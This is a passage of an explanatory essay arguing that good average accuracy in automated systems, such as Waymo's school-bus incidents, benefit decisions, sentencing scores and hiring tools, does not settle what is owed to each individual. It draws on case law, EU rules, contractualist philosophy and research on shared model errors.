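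In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations. Waymo wrote to the school district on 5 November that it had updated the software, but the district counted 19 violations by 20 November, five of them after that letter. In one, a student was still crossing the road. According to Waymo's report, the company was still sending the update to its 3,067 cars until 17 November, which partly explains those five. It doesn't explain the 20th citation, which Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) dates to 1 December. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the flaw it had found, so at least seven of the first 19 had a different cause or one that Waymo hadn't yet identified.

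The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend the service because it believed the software update had made the cars safe enough. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

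A remote assistant's mistake caused one of the later incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January, then prompted an assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A software update for the original flaw could not have prevented this. Waymo would have had to change how it trained its assistants or how much the car relied on them.

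In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and that most of the incidents NHTSA knew about had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six incidents. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars further and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

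The update may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. Suppose the cars passed 10 stopped school buses a month for two months before the update, and the update cut this by 70%, to 3 a month. There would be 20 incidents before the update and 27 over the next nine months of school. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period, and then examine what caused the later failures. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't even calculate the failure rates.

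### Why the crash record didn't settle it

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. None of the school-bus incidents had caused a collision. But a crash record could hardly have revealed this flaw before a car hit a child. Suppose that driving past a stopped school bus injures a child once in 10,000 times. Twenty-five such incidents would add 0.0025 expected injuries, too few to notice in a fleet that has more than one injury crash every week.

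Most of the record also predated the flawed version, since the cars had already driven 100 million miles by July 2025.

A more relevant comparison is with how often human drivers make the same mistake. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, since five other vehicles also passed the bus in the incident on 12 January. An Oregon Legislature document puts Austin's total for all drivers at a little over 7,000 violations. If that is a yearly figure and Waymo's cars made up 0.1% of the traffic around the buses, they would have about 7 violations a year at the human rate. At 0.5% of the traffic, they would have about 35. Without knowing Waymo's share, nobody can tell whether its 23 violations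 are better or worse than the human record.

If Waymo's cars did pass buses less often than people do, suspending the service might have put passengers into cars that were more likely to break the rule. This is a reasonable argument against the district's request, but not against the recall. The software Waymo used until August 2025 didn't have the flaw, so the company could clearly do better than the version it was running. Its own safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on the recall.

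The traffic rule also protects people in a way that an average can't, because a child stepping off a bus relies on every driver to stop and can't tell which cars belong to a fleet with a good record. Tickets alone would not have been enough for Waymo, since its first 20 citations, at $300 each, would have cost $6,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The citations mattered more because each came with a video, a date and a place, so the district could show that the cars were still passing buses after the company had said they were fixed.

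## What a good average still owes the individual

People who apply for benefits, jobs or loans rely on rules that protect each of them, such as the right to a hearing, just as a child stepping off a school bus relies on traffic rules. But a wrong decision about a person is often harder to identify than a traffic violation. A job applicant rejected by a model may never learn whether the rejection was a mistake, because nobody finds out how she would have done in the job.

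### Eldridge's disability benefits

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away a person's property without "due process of law", and courts count benefits that someone already receives as property. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) therefore required an agency to hold a hearing before it stopped a family's welfare payments.

George Eldridge asked for the same protection when officials decided that he was no longer disabled. They had relied on a questionnaire and medical reports and had let him reply in writing. He could have a hearing only after the payments stopped, and people in his position waited more than a year for the result. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough. It weighed three things:

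- what the person stands to lose,
- how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help,
- what the safeguard would cost the government.

This resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Suppose a hearing before each cut-off costs $600 and lowers the share of cut-offs that are wrongful from 4% to 2%, and each wrongful cut-off does $10,000 of harm. The hearing prevents $200 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. The Court didn't make such a calculation, and it said that cost alone isn't decisive. But it also said that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" shapes what procedures the government owes people.

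The two sides disagreed about how large that risk was. Officials eventually reversed 12.2% of all denials, or 1,220 in every 10,000. They corrected about 890 of these at a first review, which typically took two months, and the other 330 only later. The government emphasised that these later reversals made up only 3.3% of all denials. Eldridge's supporters emphasised that people who appealed again after losing the first review won 58.6% of the time. That rate implies that only about 560 in 10,000 went that far.

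None of these figures measures how often the first decisions were wrong. Claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision had been wrong. The Court gave the figures limited weight partly for that reason. The figures also leave out mistakes about people who never appealed. The Court had no good measurement of the risk of error, even though it had made that risk central to its test.

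Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home to foreclosure and was sleeping in one bed with his wife and their children. Back pay would have come too late to prevent this.

### Quality control as a form of due process

In 1974 the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings alone would not make benefit decisions accurate. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, recounts that he called on agencies to adopt a "quality assurance system", which he described as the management side of due process. An agency would look for errors in its decisions, find their causes and correct them, much as Deming wanted factories to do. A hearing corrects one claimant's decision, while a clearer form or better training can prevent the same mistake in thousands of others.

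Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, extended the idea to software, arguing that quality control could partly replace hearings that automation makes ineffective. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that an agency probably violates due process if it adopts AI without measuring how well it works. Under *Mathews*, a court has to weigh the risk of error, which it can't do if nobody knows the error rate.

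The main example is a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. It accused nearly 40,000 people, with an error rate of 93%. A reviewer who checked 20 accusations at random would have expected to find about 19 false ones, so a few days of work could have exposed the problem.

The lawsuits that followed were a poor substitute. In the federal case, the judges refused to treat the victims as one class because the system had affected them in different ways, which left only four people to continue. They lost their case against the agency's supervisors in 2023, after a dispute largely about the wording of the notices they had received. A separate state case went better for claimants and led to a $20 million settlement. But Ho and colleagues observe that the litigation largely did not address how the agency could have designed a better system.

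Human systems can fail just as badly. In 2023 US states handled nearly half of food-aid denials improperly or without adequate notice. Missouri's food-aid agency refused applicants for not having had a required interview, which it had too few staff to give them. They sued over their own refusals, and the judge sought to improve the agency's overall performance by ordering monitoring of how quickly it answered calls and offered interviews. Ho and colleagues also warn that agencies have a reason to keep bad manual systems if they have to evaluate only their AI. The researchers therefore want the amount of testing to depend on what is at stake.

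Mashaw himself criticised *Mathews* in 1976 for neglecting values other than accuracy, such as dignity. A claimant may want officials to listen to her and explain their decision even if a hearing wouldn't change the result.

### How a benchmark sample works

An agency can't learn its error rate from appeals, because the people who appeal are not typical. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that it keep a random sample of cases for people to decide without the AI tool and compare the results. They leave open how large the sample should be and how often to repeat it. An agency that decides 200,000 claims a year could do it like this:

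1. A computer picks 2,000 of the claims at random before anyone has looked at them.
2. One caseworker decides each of these claims without the tool, and another decides it with the tool.
3. The agency compares the two decisions. Suppose they agree on 1,800 claims and differ on 200.
4. Experienced staff decide the 200 disputed claims again, without knowing which earlier decision came from which caseworker. Suppose they side with the caseworker using the tool 130 times and with the other one 70 times.
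5. The experienced staff also check 200 of the 1,800 claims on which the caseworkers agreed. Suppose they find 10 mistakes, which suggests about 90 in all 1,800.

With the tool, caseworkers made about 90 + 70 = 160 mistakes, an error rate of 8%. Without it, they made about 90 + 130 = 220, or 11%. If neither method were better, each would be right on about 100 of the 200 disputed claims, with a standard deviation of about 7. The actual split, 130 to 70, is more than four standard deviations from even, so the tool almost certainly helps. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

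The disputed claims can also show where the tool does harm. Suppose 40 of the 200 come from people with mental illness, and the experienced staff reject the tool-assisted decision in 32 of them. The agency could then stop using the tool for these claims and keep it for the rest, which would be more accurate than using it everywhere or nowhere. If the agency repeats this review every few months, it will notice when the tool gets worse.

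Engstrom and Ho add that a benchmark gives an agency a standard to hold a contractor to, even if the contractor keeps its code secret, and keeps staff able to decide cases unaided. They also warn that caseworkers who learned the job with the tool may look only for the problems it flags, so their unaided decisions would share its blind spots. Caseworkers who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the sample to make the tool look bad. Engstrom and Ho suggest using people with long experience from before the tool was introduced and having them work in teams.

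Agencies have little incentive to look for failures in tools they have chosen. Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the president could require benchmarks, or that courts could treat a decision made with an untested tool as arbitrary. Individual lawsuits are unlikely to make agencies look for these failures. For example, the Social Security Administration uses a model to pick out easy claims for quick approval. An applicant whom the model wrongly passes over waits longer, but once she wins her claim and receives back pay, she has little left to sue about.

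Still, an error rate of 8% means about 15,800 of the 198,000 claimants outside the sample get a wrong decision. The benchmark shows that these people exist but doesn't identify them. A better average does nothing for them unless they can ask someone to review their case.

### Millions of posts

Social media companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that with so many posts, enforcing speech rules is always probabilistic and always involves mistakes. A company therefore has to decide which kind of mistake it prefers. Suppose a platform's model wrongly removes 200,000 posts a month. A higher threshold for removal would reduce this to 100,000 but leave up another 50,000 violent threats. Nobody can decide whether that is a good trade by reading one person's appeal.

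Douek (2022) concludes in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that lawmakers should pay more attention to decisions companies make before any case arises, such as how to design and staff the system. A review of her work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that restoring one post does not fix faulty training or organisation. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's removals, publishes decisions in only a few dozen cases a year.

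EU law requires scrutiny of both single moderation decisions and the system as a whole. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give reasons when it removes a post, and all but the smallest must let the user appeal. Platforms covered by its reporting rules must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest must also assess the risks of their whole system and pay for an independent audit.

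Single cases can still reveal what a measurement misses. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) retells how a Facebook moderator saw a photo of a white family with a Black child, with a caption saying that a home is not a home without a pet. She couldn't persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because the rules didn't cover an insult made by combining a picture with a caption. An auditor who checked decisions against those rules would have counted the decision to leave the post up as correct.

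### Fair to the group, unfair to the person

US discrimination law limits how far an employer can rely on good overall results. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test as the first step in choosing supervisors. Black candidates passed much less often than white ones, but the state then promoted a larger share of them:

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
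| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The state replied that its final results favoured Black candidates, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence five to four. The law protects each person's opportunity to compete, and promoting other Black employees did not help the four who had failed. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured something the job required.

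The dissenting judges thought this was inconsistent, because the four had used group statistics to show that the test was suspect, so the state should be able to use them in reply. But the pass rates suggest that the test may be an unfair barrier, and the promotion rates can't show that it was fair to someone who failed it. An employer that screens CVs with a model and then adjusts its shortlist to balance the final hires would have the same problem. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the statute still allows applicants to sue.

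In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer's statistics were correct. Women live longer than men on average and so draw their pensions for longer, and the department made them pay about 15% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal because the law forbids discrimination against any individual, and many women don't live as long as the average man. Those women had to pay the higher rate even though they wouldn't draw a pension for longer.

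*Manhart* doesn't forbid all generalisations, because it applied an employment law that covers only sex, race and a few other traits. A bank may still charge a borrower more because people with similar debts often fail to repay, although she might have repaid in full. Few people would want to abolish this practice, since a lender that refused to generalise would have no basis for its decisions. The case shows that accuracy isn't always enough to justify a generalisation, but it doesn't settle when accuracy is enough for traits the law doesn't protect.

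### A score for people like Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part but admitted driving the car that day, and pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. The judge consulted a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose method is a trade secret, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individual sentence based on accurate information, and that the program should not have taken his sex into account.

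In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but restricted how judges may use scores that predict reoffending. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and must have other reasons for the sentence. The presentence report must also include a warning that the score describes groups of similar offenders. If 60 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, the judge can't tell from the score whether the man in court is one of the 60.

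The court accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate, the kind of reason that failed in *Manhart*. The two courts applied different laws, but it seems odd that a pension fund must ignore a correct statistic about sex while a program that assesses criminals may use one. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, object that the court avoided asking whether an average suited Loomis's own case by relying on accuracy. They also criticise its remark that he could have denied or explained the information in his report. To challenge the score properly, he would have had to examine the data behind the program.

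### Europe's right to contest a decision

European law gives people a right that doesn't depend on a system's accuracy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

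Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have strengthened this right. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily, so the agency can't avoid the rule by leaving the final step to the lender. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

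In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The United Kingdom passed a law in 2025 that allows most fully automated decisions unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. Both the proposal and the law keep the right to contest a decision.

The right to contest a decision has two weaknesses. It helps only people who use it, and a reviewer who sees little more than the score may just follow it. A record of the reviews can expose the second weakness. Suppose random checks show that 5% of a bank's refusals are wrong, but its reviewers overturn only 0.1% of the refusals that customers contest. Contested refusals should be wrong at least as often as the others, so the reviewers are probably missing nearly all the mistakes.

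### Prospects beforehand, complaints afterwards

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about risky policies of every kind. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defended contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual people's objections without adding them together, so a minor benefit to each of a million people can't outweigh a grave harm to one.

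Contractualists disagree about when to assess these objections. On the *ex ante* view, people can object only to the prospects they face beforehand. On the *ex post* view, whoever ends up harmed can object to that harm, and the objection is just as strong if the harm was unlikely.

Johann Frick illustrates the difference in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. On the *ex post* view, doctors should use the first vaccine, because death is grounds for a stronger objection than a paralysed leg. Frick finds this hard to believe, because every parent who cared only about their own child would have good reason to choose the second. He defends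 the *ex ante* view, which Scanlon also moved towards in 2013.

If a new model makes fewer mistakes of the same kind as the old one, with the risk spread evenly, nobody has a strong objection to it on either view. The two views lead to different conclusions when an agency accepts a few large harms in return for many small gains. Suppose it abolishes hearings, which saves each of 100 million taxpayers $1 but causes 1,000 people to wrongly lose benefits worth $50,000 each. The total savings are twice the losses. On the *ex post* view, this difference in totals doesn't matter, because nobody's $1 saving compares with another person's $50,000 loss.

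A good average justifies a policy *ex ante* only if the people who bear the risk also get enough of the benefit. Here the average taxpayer gains $1 and faces an expected loss of only 50 cents, but most taxpayers will never claim these benefits and so bear none of this risk. If a million people receive the benefits, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $50 in return for $1. These recipients can reasonably reject the policy before anyone knows which of them it will harm.

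Frick adds that when a policy unfolds in stages, each stage has to be justifiable to everyone it affects at that time. For example, a lottery that picks one person for a deadly medical experiment might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, but someone would still have to force the loser to take part, and nobody could justify that to him. A similar argument applies to a claimant who brings a doctor's letter showing that a model has got her case wrong. Her low risk of an error beforehand may have justified using the model, but it doesn't justify ignoring the letter. So even the view more favorable to averages supports giving people a way to contest a decision, at least where the burden of a second look is small compared with what they stand to lose.

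### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, and that someone should be able to object even without evidence that the model got her case wrong. Under this right, a decision-maker must not assume that a rule suits someone because it is accurate on average. The more harm a decision could do, the more certain they must be before imposing it.

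The right has three parts. The first is individualisation, which means using enough relevant information about the person. The second is uncertainty, some of which remains however much information is used. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials who must decide whether to lock up a newborn baby for life as a future murderer. Even if the officials knew everything knowable that day, too much would depend on what happens later. The third is harm, which determines how much uncertainty is acceptable.

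One way to make this precise is to let *p* be the probability that a harmful decision is right, B the good it does if it is right, and C the harm it does if it is wrong. The decision does more good than harm on average only if

p > C / (B + C)

If jailing a harmless defendant is nine times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, then C is 9 and B is 1, and a judge should jail a defendant only if he is more than 90% likely to be dangerous. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention before trial, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk.

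A decision can violate this right even if its outcome is correct, as when a judge chooses the right sentence by flipping a coin. A careful judge can also respect the right and still make a mistake. This distinction helps people who can't prove that a decision was wrong. A defendant held in jail until his trial can never show that he would have returned for it if released, but he can show that the judge ignored how uncertain the prediction was.

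Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on US discrimination cases. The person affected by the decision first shows that the decision-maker neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person can then win by pointing to a better alternative that the decision-maker has the resources to adopt.

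The proposal still relies on statistics, because *p* comes from what happened to other people. It also leaves measuring harm to other work, though most disputes would probably be about that. Its main advantage is that it makes the decision-maker justify using the model on this person. A company would have to explain how confident the model was in that person's case and why that was enough, rather than say only "our model is 94% accurate."

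### One person, refused everywhere

Someone whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, but this is less help if they all use the same model. Suppose a million good applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them:

| | Employers' errors are unrelated | All use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Total wrongful rejections | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
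| Applicants whom all ten reject | Almost certainly 0 | 100,000 |

No employer could detect the difference in its own record, however carefully it measured it.

In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether different systems fail the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were unrelated. If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, unrelated errors would leave 1% rejected by both. If 4% are rejected by both, the ratio is 4. In tests on standard datasets, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

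*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups and colleagues, examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, using 11 datasets. All the systems misclassified some of the same inputs. When one system improved, it did so mostly on inputs that a competitor already classified correctly, so the number that every system got wrong hardly fell. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a badly blurred photo is hard for any system. The tests don't measure how often real employers reject the same person.

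The problem may grow as models get better. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of language models often give the same wrong answer, and that larger and more accurate models have more similar errors, even when different companies built them. An employer that switches to a more accurate model might therefore lower its own error rate but leave the applicants it still wrongly rejects with fewer other employers likely to accept them.

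Derek Mobley's lawsuit in California concerns this kind of harm. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday and that every employer rejected him. In May 2025 a judge allowed his age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Because it supplies many employers, Workday could at least count how many qualified people all of them reject.

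Many people who are repeatedly rejected have no discrimination claim, since what they share may be an unusual career or a strangely formatted CV. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider such cases in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They think an employer that rejects applicants for an arbitrary reason may be foolish but doesn't necessarily wrong them. In their view, the wrong arises when one arbitrary rule shuts someone out of a large part of the job market. They suggest adding some randomness to the decisions. If ten employers each gave a borderline applicant a separate 20% chance of an interview, she would have an 89% chance of getting at least one.

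Choosing randomly among borderline applicants would make employers' decisions somewhat less accurate if the model ranks those applicants better than chance. Random choice also can't help people who depend on a single agency for their benefits. They can't apply elsewhere, so they need a right to contest the decision more than job applicants do.

### What happens after the score

Narayanan doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants gained more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties began releasing more people while judges in racially mixed cities changed less, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, Black and white defendants had similar increases in release. An auditor who examined only the scores would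 have missed these effects.

Audits can also examine the wrong property, since a hiring program could treat every group equally and still be useless for choosing employees. Sellers of hiring software often advertise that it has passed tests for bias, but Narayanan knows of no seller that has let outsiders test whether its software predicts who will do the job well. In one experiment, journalists gave a video-interview program the same recording with a bookshelf added to the background, and the candidate's score went up considerably.

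This is a strong objection to judging a system by its model's error rate alone, but not to keeping records. Researchers learned what had happened in Kentucky by comparing who went free before and after the change, which is also aggregate evidence. A benchmark sample also avoids part of the problem, because it compares caseworkers' decisions with and without the tool. The agency should then also measure the outcomes people care about, such as whether they received their money and how long it took.

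Other complaints don't involve countable errors. Narayanan thinks employers demean applicants, many of them seeking low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, by making them perform for a machine that may not work. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that organisations owe people reasons and a chance to object because human officials are hard to understand and make mistakes, and that organisations still owe people both after replacing the officials with software.

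In one reported case, an assessor in Arkansas was filling in a form to determine how much home care a disabled person needed. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. The software would have processed that answer correctly every time, but the person needed someone who could see that the question was wrong for them.
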